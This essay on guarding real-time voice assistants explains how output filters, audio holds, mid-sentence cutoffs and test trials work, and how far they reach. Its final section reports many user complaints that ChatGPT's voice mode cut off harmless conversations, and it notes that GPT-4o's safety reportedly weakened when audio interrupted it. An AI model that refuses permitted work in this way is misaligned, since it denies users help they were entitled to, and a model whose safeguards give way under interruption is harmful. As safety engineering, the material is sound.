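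When the sentence comes later, the system has had time to generate audio ahead of playback. Speech that starts *s* seconds into the reply was generated after *s*/3 seconds, so its look-ahead is two-thirds of *s*. The look-ahead reaches 1.93 seconds when *s* is 2.9, so the verdict on a sentence that begins at 2.9 seconds or later arrives before the listener hears any of it.

If the system generates audio only at playback speed, the look-ahead stays at zero. The sentence takes four seconds to generate and 0.6 seconds to check, so the listener hears all ten words and 0.6 seconds of whatever comes next. To prevent this, the system would have to hold the audio for 4.6 seconds.

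The table shows the same calculation with the generation speeds reported for two Qwen models. The calculation assumes that the speed stays constant and the device plays the first audio immediately.

| Generation speed | Time to generate one second of speech | Words heard if the sentence opens the reply | Start time after which the listener hears none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 0.15 s | 3 | 1.4 s |
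| Three times playback speed | 0.33 s | 5 | 2.9 s |
| Qwen3-Omni, one user | 0.47 s | 6 | 4.7 s |
| Qwen3-Omni, six simultaneous requests | 0.66 s | 8 | 9.5 s |
| Playback speed | 1 s | All 10 | Never |

Faster generation helps, but it can't stop listeners from hearing some unchecked speech at the start. Even if the system generated the whole sentence instantly, one or two words would play before the 0.6-second check finished.

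Reading a text plan instead of the audio reduces the exposure much further. Qwen3.8-Omni delivered its first text about 0.39 seconds before its first audio and generated about 85 tokens per second. At that rate, a 15-token sentence would be complete in 0.18 seconds, and the filter would take another 0.6 seconds to check it. The result would arrive 0.78 seconds after the first text, or 0.39 seconds after the first sound. The listener would have heard one word by then, and holding the audio for 0.4 seconds would prevent that.

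### Why full-duplex systems have little look-ahead

A turn-based model has the whole request before it answers, so it can generate the reply as fast as the hardware allows and get ahead of playback.

In *Building Voice Agents*, OpenAI explains that generating the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so a check can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it. This is least likely to work at the start of a response. If the transcript is generated at three times playback speed and each check takes 0.6 seconds, about seven words would play before the check on the first 100 characters finished.

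A full-duplex model can't build up the same lead, because the user's next word may make the unplayed speech obsolete. Uberti and Malkani's account of GPT-Live supports this indirectly. They contrast its strict frame schedule with turn-based systems, which could tolerate some variation in when audio arrived. One late frame would matter little in a system with several seconds of finished speech in reserve. But Uberti and Malkani don't report how fast GPT-Live generates speech.

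*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model, computes a second of audio in about 0.6 seconds. A turn-based model with the same speed would gain 0.4 seconds of look-ahead for every second of speech. PersonaPlex has to wait for the user's next piece of audio, so its speed gives it spare computing time but little look-ahead.

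Other models barely keep up with playback. In *DuplexCadence* (2026), a live full-duplex model initially took 14% longer to generate speech than to play it. After improvements to the software that ran it, the model generated speech 2% faster than playback. Even if the model could use this margin to run ahead, it would gain only 0.08 seconds over a four-second sentence.

Bian and colleagues studied four models that divide the conversation into one-second chunks. For each chunk, the model takes in the new audio and then decides whether to listen, speak or use a tool. While the model is listening, its hardware is idle 70% to 89% of the time. The researchers used this idle time to draft the model's next output, assuming the user would stay silent. Across all four models, the draft matched the real output in 95.3% of chunks.

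A filter could check such a draft before the user's audio arrives, although Bian and colleagues used the drafts only for speed. This would gain at most about a second. The 95.3% also includes the many chunks in which the model keeps listening, so it doesn't measure how often a draft correctly predicts a spoken sentence.

Full-duplex models that write text before speaking could give a filter more time. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes one in which a Thinker and a Talker run in parallel, and each piece of audio can be ready before it finishes playing. A filter could check the Thinker's text early, even though the audio is produced almost no time before it plays. The filter would gain more time if the Thinker wrote further ahead, but the assistant would then be slower to adapt when the user interrupts.

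A player could also build a hold gradually by stretching the speech, as broadcasters do. WebRTC, which carries GPT-Live's audio, already stretches sound slightly to cover late packets. But a player that slows speech by 10% would need 46 seconds of speech to build a 4.6-second hold, and many spoken replies are shorter than that.

### OpenAI's hold-and-release procedure

Broadcasters hold audio for a set time and then play it unless somebody stops it, so speech gets through if the decision to stop it comes too late. For developers who need to check GPT-Live's speech before playback, OpenAI describes a stricter arrangement in which nothing plays until a check has approved it.

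The developer's own player or relay has to receive the audio and keep it from the caller. The separate control connection that OpenAI offers for monitoring a call isn't enough by itself, because it can't control playback. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The application collects audio until it detects the end of a stretch of speech. GPT-Live doesn't mark these boundaries for this purpose, so the developer has to add a voice activity detector, which distinguishes speech from silence.
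2. The application waits for the transcript of that segment and sends it to the filter. It continues to receive new audio and text in the meantime.
3. If the segment passes, the application plays the original audio. If the segment fails, the transcript is missing or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio and uses a safe fallback.
4. If the caller interrupts, the application clears all the waiting audio and ignores any approval that arrives later. Each segment needs an identifier so that a late approval can't release old speech.

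Matching the text to the audio takes some care, because the transcript's times are approximate and OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* says that audio on the main WebSocket has no timing information. Copies of the audio on the control connection have times, but these don't show when the caller heard it. The developer also has to decide when a segment's transcript is complete. A laugh may have no transcript, so the strict rule would probably discard it.

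For the ten-word sentence, this procedure would take at least 4.6 seconds if GPT-Live generates speech at playback speed. The voice activity detector adds further delay because it needs some silence to recognise the end of a segment. The reply would therefore start after about five seconds instead of in under one.

Uneven segments can also create silence in the middle of a reply. Suppose the first segment lasts four seconds and the next lasts eight, with no pause between them. The first is ready to play after 4.6 seconds and finishes at 8.6, but the second isn't ready until 12.6, so the caller hears four seconds of silence. Limiting every segment to four seconds would avoid this gap, though some segments would end mid-sentence.

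A long hold also disrupts the timing that makes full-duplex speech useful. With a five-second hold, GPT-Live may say "mm-hmm" at the right moment, but the caller hears it five seconds later, perhaps during a different sentence. If the caller breaks the silence with "Hello?", the model may treat this as an interruption of an answer it has already given but the caller has not yet heard.

Discarded speech remains in GPT-Live's context, so the model may later refer to something the caller never heard. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) presents a full-duplex model that could reduce this problem. It receives its own speech as an input, but only the part that has already played to the user, so a sentence withheld by a filter wouldn't appear there. The sentence could still appear in the model's separate text stream, so the developer would have to correct that stream too.

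### Choosing what to hold

A hold delays every reply it applies to, while the harm it prevents may be rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 opens with the disallowed sentence from the example. Holding every opening for 1.93 seconds would make users wait a total of about 5.4 hours for each time it kept someone from hearing those five words. That much waiting isn't worth it to block a mild insult, but it may well be to block instructions on suicide.

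Developers can reduce the cost by holding only some speech, or by filling the silence.

| Approach | What the listener notices | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything until approved | A delay before each reply, and sometimes between sentences | Harm that the filter misses |
| Hold only the opening | One delay per reply | Later harm, if generation slows down or a check takes too long |
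| Hold only risky topics | A delay on sensitive questions | Harm in a reply to a harmless-looking question |
| Play a prepared filler during a hold | Less silence, but the answer comes no sooner | The same as for the hold that it covers |

Holding the opening works well when the system generates speech faster than it plays. The hold also delays the rest of the reply, so later sentences benefit from both the hold and the growing look-ahead. In the example at three times playback speed, an initial hold of 1.93 seconds would protect the opening sentence and a 20-word sentence after it. If the system generates speech at playback speed, the look-ahead doesn't grow, so the full 4.6-second hold has to continue throughout the reply.

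To hold audio only for risky topics, the system has to classify the user's request before the reply starts playing. OpenAI says developers using its turn-based Realtime API can turn off automatic responses and start each one after checking the request. If 5% of requests lead to a two-second hold, the average delay rises by only 0.1 seconds. But people who ask about overdoses or self-harm wait the full two seconds, and they may be the most likely to take a silence badly.

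A prepared filler can help cover the hold. The developer records a phrase such as "Let me check that for you" and approves it in advance, so it needs no further check. The phrase lasts about 2.4 seconds, which is longer than the 1.93-second hold in the example. AI Engineer's *Building voice agents with OpenAI*, which covers a 2025 workshop, describes a similar effect in which a background model finished its work while the assistant's spoken acknowledgement was still playing.

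In one condition of Maslych and colleagues' study, characters filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This significantly improved ratings of their speed at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds but not at 1.5, and it didn't significantly improve ratings of competence or engagement at any delay. A loading icon with a processing sound made no significant difference. Fillers therefore seem most useful for long holds, and there is less reason to play one before every reply.

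The filler should also not promise anything, since the filter may still block the answer. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) notes that repeated corrections in spoken dialogue harm users' trust. Developers need to measure the time to the real answer, since a quick filler can make a slow system look fast. OpenAI recommends timing acknowledgements separately for this reason.

For a casual assistant, speed matters in every reply and most replies are harmless. If the system has a text plan and normally starts speaking in half a second, it can hold the opening for about 0.4 seconds and stay within the one-second budget. Later sentences can rely on look-ahead. The assistant should hold replies on the most dangerous topics until the filter approves them, and play a neutral filler during the wait. A full-duplex assistant can monitor ordinary conversation during playback and send risky questions to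 a text model, whose answer the application checks before it is spoken.

A bank's phone line should hold all audio until it has been checked, because even a few words can do harm if they give a wrong balance or promise a refund. Callers are also used to waiting while somebody looks up an account. A cascaded system suits this product because it can check a complete sentence, including its figures, before the synthesiser speaks it. If the wait exceeds a second or so, the assistant should say what it is doing so that the caller doesn't take the pause as a sign of bad news.

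A product for children should also hold everything and discard anything that the filter hasn't approved in time. The developer can keep the wait short by limiting the length of replies. With a text plan like Qwen3.8-Omni's, the filter could approve a complete ten-word reply about 0.8 seconds after the first text appears. A full-duplex model without a text plan would have to hold the same reply for 4.6 seconds. Maslych and colleagues tested only adults, so the developer would have to find out how long children will wait.

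## Stopping the voice, and what to do next

When an output filter fires during playback, the listener has already heard part of the reply, more is waiting in the device's queue or crossing the network, and the model may still be generating the rest. The assistant may also have started to act on what it is saying.

Suppose a pharmacy's voice assistant says, "You can take twelve of those a day, so I'll order you three more packs." Twelve is a dangerous dose, and the filter flags it just after the caller hears the word "twelve." The software has to silence the rest of the sentence, stop the order and give the caller the right dose.

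### The procedure in order

The software should go through seven steps:

1. Mute the assistant on the caller's device, or on the media relay that passes audio to it. If the software only sends a command to the model, the caller keeps hearing the audio that has already left the model.
2. Empty the playback queue and drop any old audio that is still arriving. A muted player can keep the rest of the sentence in memory, and the caller then hears "of those a day" when the sound comes back.
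3. Stop the model or redirect it. Otherwise it carries on with the same answer and refills the queue.
4. Block any action that depends on the reply. Otherwise the pharmacy ships three packs that the caller never heard about.
5. Record how much the caller heard. Without this record, the model may later assume that the caller knows about the order, and a reviewer can't tell whether the word "twelve" reached anyone.
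6. Choose the next message. After an unexplained silence the caller may say "Hello?", and the model may respond by starting the same answer again.
7. Turn the sound back on only when the old audio is gone. If the player resumes too early, a leftover piece of the old answer can play just before the correction, or in the middle of it.

Muting comes first because it is the fastest way to change what the caller hears. But the software shouldn't wait for each step to finish before starting the next. It can mute the player, send the stop command and block the order within the same few milliseconds. If the pending action is a bank transfer, blocking it is the most urgent step because a transfer is harder to undo than a spoken sentence.

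OpenAI warns that stopping a GPT-Live assistant's speech doesn't stop its backend work. To block the action, the application should mark the request as blocked in its own records and check that mark before every tool call, including calls already in the queue. It also has to discard late results from work it has tried to cancel. The assistant may say that it hasn't placed an order when the order has gone through, so only the order record can confirm whether it was placed.

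For the riskiest actions, a developer can require approval in advance. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* explains that the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building assistants, can pause a tool call until somebody approves or rejects it. With that pause, a filter that fires two seconds late can still prevent the order.

### Why telling the model to stop doesn't silence it

A stop command affects only speech that the model has not generated yet. The pharmacy sentence has 15 words and takes about six seconds to say. Qwen3.8-Omni takes 0.15 seconds to generate each second of speech, so a model that fast generates the whole sentence in 0.9 seconds. The caller hears "twelve" after about 1.6 seconds. By then the model has finished, so a stop command has no effect and the other eleven words play from the queue. If the software mutes the player instead, and the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive,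 the caller hears less than one more word.

GPT-Live probably generates speech closer to the moment of playback, so less of it is waiting to be played. But the developer can't simply switch the model off mid-sentence. The nearest control is `session.instructions.append`, which adds an instruction to the running conversation and can interrupt speech in progress. OpenAI's example tells the model to stop speaking, drop the last request, refuse briefly and wait. The instruction has to reach the server and enter the model's context before the model can react, and OpenAI notes that the model may respond before it has used the whole instruction. Meanwhile, the player may hold up to a second of speech, which is two or three words.

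The developer should write this instruction in advance and keep the caller's words out of it. If the software pasted in the request that caused the problem, a caller could phrase the request so that it worked as an instruction to the model.

When the server acknowledges the instruction, the text has probably entered the context, but the model may not have followed it and the loudspeaker may still be playing audio. OpenAI tells developers not to treat the acknowledgment as a signal to resume playback.

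The `session.input_audio.mute` command is also easy to misuse, because it silences the caller's microphone rather than the assistant. If a developer sent it by mistake, the assistant would keep talking and could no longer hear the caller.

Many developers will run the filter on their own server, using the separate control connection that OpenAI calls a sideband. That connection can't control playback, so the server needs another way to tell the caller's app or the media relay to mute the voice. Muting at the relay works even if the app has frozen, but it can't stop audio that the relay has already sent.

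Resuming is also awkward with GPT-Live, because no event marks the end of one spoken answer. A cautious approach is to keep the model muted, play a recorded message, and unmute only when the output transcript shows the model has moved on from the old answer. The transcript's times are approximate, so the developer should leave a margin before unmuting.

### Comparing the controls

Interfaces other than OpenAI's also have controls for this. Deepgram's *Interruption handling* describes an `Interrupt` command for Flux, the company's speech synthesiser, which a developer might use in a cascaded system. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes a second model that monitors a call and sends guidance to the first. The table shows how much of the work each control does.

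| Control | What it stops | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live, added instruction | The model's current answer, if the model complies | Mute the player, clear the queue, decide when to resume |
| Realtime API over WebRTC | Generation and unplayed audio, with two separate commands | Supply the filter and the next message |
| Realtime API over a WebSocket | Generation | Stop the player and report how much it played |
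| Agents SDK output guardrails | The current response, when a transcript check fails | Stop the player if the connection is a WebSocket |
| Background observer | Nothing; it changes the next reply | Add a way to cut speech, and a check on the assistant's words |
| Flux `Interrupt` | Speech synthesis | Stop the player and the language model, drop late audio |

In the Realtime API, `response.cancel` stops generation and `output_audio_buffer.clear` removes the audio that the server hasn't played. Microsoft, which offers the same interface on its own cloud, tells developers to send the cancel command first. Otherwise, the model could still be generating audio and refill the buffer. Microsoft limits the clear command to WebRTC, while OpenAI also lists it for telephone calls over SIP. A developer building a phone service should test the clear command on the connection the service will use.

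When a caller interrupts on one of those connections, the server automatically cancels the response and removes the unplayed audio. The developer's software has to send the commands to do this if a filter triggers the interruption, so testing that a person can talk over the assistant doesn't show that the filter can stop it.

The Agents SDK does more automatically. Its output guardrails run on the transcript as it grows, and a failed check cuts off the response and raises an event called `guardrail_tripped`. The SDK also clears the buffered audio over WebRTC, but OpenAI says an application using a WebSocket still has to stop its own player. OpenAI notes that the Python version reports a failed check as an event instead of raising an exception. A developer who copies the error handling from a text assistant may therefore never notice a failed check. The SDK can also run the check just once,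 on the finished transcript. This can still stop the rest of a reply, because the transcript is usually complete before the audio finishes playing, but the caller may hear more of it first.

LiveKit's observer works on a slower cycle. After each thing the caller says, a more capable model reviews up to ten of the caller's recent turns for problems such as threats, fraud or an emergency. If it finds one, it adds an instruction to the assistant's context, and the assistant follows it in its next reply. The observer never interrupts, and as published it doesn't review the assistant's own words, so it would not have caught "twelve". It also adds each kind of instruction only once per call, so if a caller makes a second threat ten minutes after the first, the assistant gets no reminder.

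Deepgram designed `Interrupt` for callers who talk over the assistant, but a filter can use it too. The application first stops its player, without waiting for the server, and then reports how many milliseconds of audio it had played. Flux stops synthesising and returns the text split into the parts the caller did and didn't hear. The application should drop any leftover audio that arrives before this response.

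Flux ignores some interrupts. Each interrupt has to report a later position than the one before, counted from the start of the session. If the application restarts its count with every reply, Deepgram rejects the command with a warning and synthesis continues. Flux also ignores an interrupt that arrives before it has generated any audio or while it is still processing an earlier interrupt. The caller hears nothing at that moment because playback is muted, but new audio keeps arriving, so the application has to treat these warnings as failures.

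### When the model remembers something the caller never heard

After a cut, the model's record of the conversation should contain exactly what the caller heard. Suppose the model generated a complete sentence about an order, but the caller heard only "You can take twelve" before the cut. If the record keeps the whole sentence, the assistant may later say, "Those packs should arrive on Friday." If the record loses the sentence completely, the caller may ask, "Did you say twelve?" and the assistant won't be able to tell what the question refers to.

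The Realtime API comes close to this by truncating the message. On a WebSocket, the application sends `conversation.item.truncate` with how many milliseconds of audio it played, and the server deletes the rest from the conversation. The server can't cut the transcript at exactly the same point, so it deletes the truncated message's transcript. Microsoft explains that this keeps the context free of text the user doesn't know about.

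Truncating an interrupted response protects the conversation but destroys evidence. OpenAI notes that the SDK's history keeps no final transcript of responses cut short by an interruption, and safety reviewers need to read those responses most. Developers should save the transcript fragments as they arrive, along with the playback position and the filter's decision, before truncating anything.

The playback position must also be accurate. By default, the Python SDK may assume the caller has heard all the generated audio, which is close enough when the player is on the same machine. On a telephone call the audio arrives later, and OpenAI recommends a playback tracker that reports actual progress. Without one, truncation can leave several unheard words in the record.

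In GPT-Live, speech that the application discards stays in the model's context. The developer can't remove it but can add a note with `session.thinking.append`, which supplies facts without asking the model to say them immediately. For the pharmacy call, the note might read, "The caller heard only the first four words of your last answer. The dose was wrong and no order exists." The note should not repeat the wrong dose, because OpenAI warns that the assistant may say aloud anything it receives this way. OpenAI doesn't prescribe such a note, so a developer would have to test whether it works.

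The note may also be lost during a long call. When the call fills more than 90% of GPT-Live's context, the service replaces the running model with a fresh one, which gets the developer's original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of recent or summarised conversation. A correction from early in the call is not part of the original instructions, so the new model may not receive it. The application should keep important corrections in its own records and send them again when they matter.

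A cut usually falls in the middle of a word, and logs can't show whether a caller who heard half of "twelve" understood it. To be safe, the software should assume that the caller heard the word when deciding whether to correct something harmful, and that the caller missed it when deciding whether they know about something useful, such as a warning.

### Choosing a response

Cutting the sound is only one possible response. The right one depends on how much harm each further word would do and how much harm a mistaken intervention would cause.

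| Response | Typical use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steer silently | A conversation that is drifting towards a problem | The current sentence continues |
| Finish the sentence, then correct it | A wrong appointment date | The listener hears the whole mistake |
| Cut at once | A dangerous dose, private data, weapon instructions | A false alarm is very noticeable |
| Play a spoken safety message | Self-harm, or any cut that needs an explanation | It may sound like an accusation |
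| Send support resources as text | A helpline number or a link | Useless to a caller with no screen |
| End the call | Repeated attempts to get dangerous help | It can abandon someone who needs help |

The main advantage of silent steering is that mistakes do little harm. If the software wrongly instructs the assistant to be more careful, the caller will probably not notice. The filter can therefore steer at a much lower probability of harm than it needs to cut the speech off. Suppose letting a harmful passage continue is nine times as bad as a false cutoff. By the rule for setting thresholds, the filter should cut when the probability of harm reaches 10%. If a mistaken steer does a tenth of the damage of a false cutoff, the threshold for steering falls to about 1%. The real figure should be somewhat higher, since steering prevents less harm than cutting does.

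Letting the sentence finish makes sense when the remaining words add no harm. If an assistant says "Your appointment is on Tuesday at ten" and the day is wrong, cutting it off after "Tuesday" gains nothing and leaves the caller to work out why the voice stopped. The assistant can finish and add, "Sorry, that's Wednesday." Finishing is also better when a cut would remove a qualification, such as the warning at the end of the earlier answer about sleeping tablets.

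An immediate cut helps most when the harm grows with every word. If an assistant starts reading out another customer's 16-digit card number, stopping after four digits prevents nearly all the damage. An insult has usually hurt the listener by the time a filter can react, so a cut protects them only from the next one. The pharmacy sentence falls in between, because the caller has already heard the dose, but a cut still stops the talk of extra packs from confirming it.

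A spoken message explains the silence to a caller who may be unable to look at a screen, for example because they are driving or holding the phone to one ear. When the wording must be exact, OpenAI recommends that the application play a recording, because GPT-Live may paraphrase a message, add to it or stay silent. The first words should be neutral, such as "I need to stop there", because some callers will hear them after a false alarm. In a call about suicide, the message must also offer help, and stopping the voice without offering any may be worse than letting it continue.

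Text is better than speech for details that people need to keep. Few callers can write down a telephone number as fast as an assistant says it. A message on the screen also doesn't interrupt, so the system can send a helpline number after a signal too weak to justify stopping the speech. Text should supplement the spoken message, since many voice users aren't looking at a screen and some can't see one.

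Ending the call is the only response that rules out further attempts in the same conversation. If a filter misses 1% of harmful replies and the attempts are independent, a caller who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a proxy (a program that sits between an application and its model) that can end a session after a set number of violations in the caller's speech. A developer could count blocked replies in the same way. A fixed count is a poor rule for self-harm, where a caller may trigger the filter repeatedly because they are in danger.

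The application has to disconnect the line to end a call, because the assistant's goodbye doesn't hang up. In OpenAI's example procedure, the application finishes playing the farewell, then disconnects, cancels pending work and blocks any further changes.

### What a spoken correction can repair

Cutting off the pharmacy sentence after "You can take twelve" leaves the caller with a false belief, which the assistant now has to correct. Two lines of research help show how well a correction might work. Neither tested voice assistants interrupted by a filter, so everything that follows about assistants is an inference.

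In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied repair, which is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding in conversation. They found that speakers repair their own talk far more often than others repair it for them. In *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, Schegloff explains that they chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people also repair talk that contains no identifiable error.

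They also separated starting a repair from completing it. In the pharmacy call, the filter finds the problem, but the assistant can still fix it by saying, "Sorry, I gave you the wrong dose. It's eight a day at most." To the caller, this should sound like ordinary self-repair, while an error announced in a different recorded voice would be more like a stranger interrupting. The research therefore supports a correction in the assistant's own voice, straight after the mistake. If the application uses a recording to guarantee exact wording, the developer should make it with the assistant's preset voice.

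The study doesn't show that listeners are more likely to believe a self-correction. "Preference" here is a technical term for how conversation is organised, and the authors say it doesn't refer to anyone's motives.

The second line of research examines whether people stop using information after someone corrects it. In a typical experiment, participants read a report of 10 to 15 short statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people who read the correction rely on the false cause less than people who don't, but often still more than people who never read about the false cause. Psychologists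 call this the continued influence effect.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* cites studies in which the effect remained even when participants remembered the correction or had been warned beforehand that false information tends to persist. A caller who says "OK, eight" may therefore still be influenced by "twelve" when deciding next week whether nine is too many.

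Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes one theory, that people recall the false statement but not its correction. If so, the assistant should link the two clearly, so that remembering one brings back the other. Another theory is that people fail to update their understanding of the whole event, in which case the assistant should also withdraw whatever followed from the mistake: "Eight a day at most, so you have enough for this week and I haven't ordered any more." A good correction can do both in two sentences.

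The effect may be smaller in a voice call. The experiments use written reports about fictional events, and recent work such as *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) still studies people as they read. The false statement in these reports usually explains why something happened, whereas a dose is a single fact with a simple replacement. The effect also varies by subject. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes mixed evidence on whether withdrawn accusations still affect what people think of a person. The assistant can also correct itself within seconds, but a caller can't reread a spoken correction and may miss it while reacting to the interruption.

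For safety planning, it seems best to assume that a correction repairs only part of the damage. Reducing how much of the faulty speech the caller hears matters more than wording the apology well. When the correction involves a dose or a payment, the assistant can ask the caller to repeat the new figure, which at least shows that the caller heard it.

A correction can't undo harm that doesn't depend on a false belief. If the assistant has read out someone's address, the caller will still have it after any correction. The same is true of working instructions for a weapon. The assistant would be lying if it said they were wrong, and saying they were right but forbidden would confirm that they work. When speech is cut off for this reason, the assistant should decline briefly and not describe what it withheld.

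### Testing at the listener's speaker

A server log can record that the software sent a stop command, but only a recording at the loudspeaker or headset shows when the sound stopped. The sound can continue after the command because of delays in the network, the player's queue or the device, such as a wireless headset. OpenAI can supply a stereo recording of a stored GPT-Live session, with the caller on one channel and the assistant on the other. That recording can't show what audio the developer's player muted or discarded after receiving it.

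Developers should test the filter and the stopping procedure separately. To test the stopping procedure, they can trigger a false "harmful" result at a chosen moment while the assistant is saying something harmless. If the voice doesn't stop, the filter can't be the cause. They can then test both together using replies that are actually harmful.

In each trial, the developer should measure the time from the verdict to silence and count the words that play in between. OpenAI recommends checking the blocked action, the application's records, the corrective speech and the actual playback separately, because any of them can fail while the others work.

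| Situation | How to produce it | A trial passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | Issue the verdict on the first word | The voice stops within the limit, and the reply doesn't restart |
| Trigger in the middle | Issue it several seconds into a long reply | No later sentence plays |
| Slow check | Delay the verdict by two seconds | Exposure matches the calculated value, and the late verdict doesn't stop a newer, acceptable reply |
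| Failed check | Disconnect the classifier | The product follows its rule for failures, such as muting or continuing |
| Queued audio | Slow the network, then release the delayed audio in a burst | None of the burst plays |
| Simultaneous speech | Have the caller talk as the verdict arrives | The old answer stays silent, and the assistant responds to the caller |
| Pending action | Issue the verdict while a tool is running | The order or booking record is unchanged, even after a late result |
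| Recovery | Ask two follow-up questions after the cut | The assistant doesn't mention unheard speech, and all new speech is audible |
| Acceptable speech | Run sensitive but legitimate calls | Nothing stops |

The slow check needs the most care because its verdict may arrive when the assistant is already answering another question. A stop command with no identifier would then cut off the wrong reply, so each verdict should include an identifier for the passage it refers to. If that passage has finished playing, the software has to decide whether to correct it.

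Simultaneous speech can trigger two interruptions at once, one from the caller and one from the filter, and Flux would ignore the second if it were still processing the first. The caller's voice may also make the model less safe. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safety weakened when audio interrupted it mid-answer. Newer models may have improved, but including such interruptions in every set of trials takes little effort.

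GPT-Live makes repeated tests easier. A developer can save a conversation just before the problem occurs and start any number of new sessions from that point, which OpenAI calls forking. Each session gets the same next sentence from the caller, so differences in the outcome come from the model and the software.

A clean result from these trials still leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the voice stops in time in all 300 independent trials. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be:

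*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049*

If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials would be just under 5%, so a developer who sees none can rule out a miss rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. A service with 10,000 dangerous replies a year could pass this test and still let nearly 100 of them through. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. With one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

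The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred forks of one conversation mostly show how the system handles that conversation, so the developer needs many different callers, topics, devices and network conditions. The calculation also applies to each situation separately. If the 300 trials cover six situations with 50 trials each, a perfect score in one situation rules out only a miss rate above about 6% for that situation.

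## Mid-sentence cutoffs in ChatGPT and other voice products

By October 2024, people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode had reported that it stopped partway through a reply and a different voice said, "My guidelines won't let me talk about that." The usual voice then came back, sometimes apologised for a glitch, and continued the conversation. Most people who complained had been talking about something harmless.

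McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that OpenAI will retire Advanced Voice Mode from ChatGPT on December 11, 2026, except for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live can't handle yet. According to OpenAI, nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live. Advanced Voice Mode's mid-sentence cutoffs are still worth studying because listeners described them in detail and OpenAI published an account of the checks it was running.

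### What users heard

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*, one user wrote that they were interrupted repeatedly until they gave up on the conversation. Others were interrupted while discussing code, physics, or how things look on a radiograph. In another thread, *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, a user was interrupted every minute or two when talking about science, AI architecture and Roman emperors. A user in *Advanced voice mode constantly interrupting me* couldn't discuss the Bible.

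Long conversations seemed to go worse than short ones. One user found that a new chat helped for a few minutes before the interruptions returned. Another, who was practising Italian, thought the problem got worse the longer they used the app. A third got the message every 30 seconds, and then the call disconnected.

Complaints also often involve foreign languages. People learning Spanish and Japanese described repeated cutoffs, and a German speaker couldn't hear translations of basic words because the system flagged them. OpenAI lists language practice as a use of ChatGPT's voice features, so the false cutoffs affected an ordinary use of the product. Several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions or were thinking about it.

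The most detailed account is *Losing the plot*, in which the blogger 0x4d44 describes morning walks on which ChatGPT made up short stories in Spanish and asked questions about them. This worked well for about 45 minutes, but the voice was then cut off about once a minute for the last 15 minutes of the hour that the service allowed each day. The stories were about scarecrows, fountains and enchanted forests throughout. After a cutoff, the transcript contained more text than the voice had spoken, as one would expect if the system had already written the reply when it stopped the playback.

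These posts show that the cutoffs happened to some people, but not how common they were, because people whose conversations went smoothly had little reason to join a thread about a bug. The threads also overrepresent cases where the system blocked an acceptable answer. As a commenter in *Advanced voice mode constantly interrupting me* pointed out, users notice those at once but rarely notice when the system lets through an answer it should have blocked.

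### Which check was responsible

Two months earlier, OpenAI had admitted in the GPT-4o system card that it disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary. The admission is in a footnote attached to both the voice classifier's results and a score for wrongly refused requests, so it doesn't show which check was at fault.

GPT-4o avoided refusing acceptable requests 82% of the time in speech and 81% in text, so speaking didn't by itself make the model refuse more. This makes it slightly more likely that the cutoffs came from the checks around the model. But OpenAI's test used requests read by a speech synthesiser, and a long conversation in two languages may go differently.

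The table compares the possible causes with what users reported.

| Possible cause | Reports it would explain | Reports it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter on the user's speech | Trouble with foreign languages and background noise, which both cause transcription errors | Why the same kind of story passed for 45 minutes |
| Text filter on the assistant's speech | Trouble with history or the Bible, where violent words are common | Why scarecrows and fountains set it off |
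| Voice classifier | Cutoffs on any topic, late in a session | Why the conversation usually continued, when OpenAI described ending it |
| The model's own refusal | The wording of the message | Why a different voice spoke it |

None of these checks explains every report, and more than one may have been active. The voice classifier fits 0x4d44's account best, because the blogger also heard other voices, sometimes male, start to answer ChatGPT's questions. If the model's voice tended to drift late in a session, some of the cutoffs may have been correct under the classifier's rule, and only the message about guidelines was wrong. This is a guess, since 0x4d44 doesn't report whether the voice changed just before a cutoff.

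In the same account, 0x4d44 also heard enough of the wrong voices to recognise that some were male, so the classifier either missed them or reacted late, although it had missed none in OpenAI's own tests. The account is first-hand, but it comes from one person and gives no timings.

ChatGPT also spoke sentences that never appeared in the transcript, so a filter reading the same transcript could not have detected them. One of them, about somebody photographing flowers and dogs, appeared in several stories, and 0x4d44 answered questions wrongly after mistaking it for part of the plot.

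Users could not work out the cause. One suspected their headset microphone and wondered whether the system was flagging their voice or the reply it was about to speak. Others suspected their custom instructions. When a user asked the assistant why it had stopped, it agreed to continue but did not explain. The model may not have had this information, because a filter outside it can stop a reply without passing the reason back.

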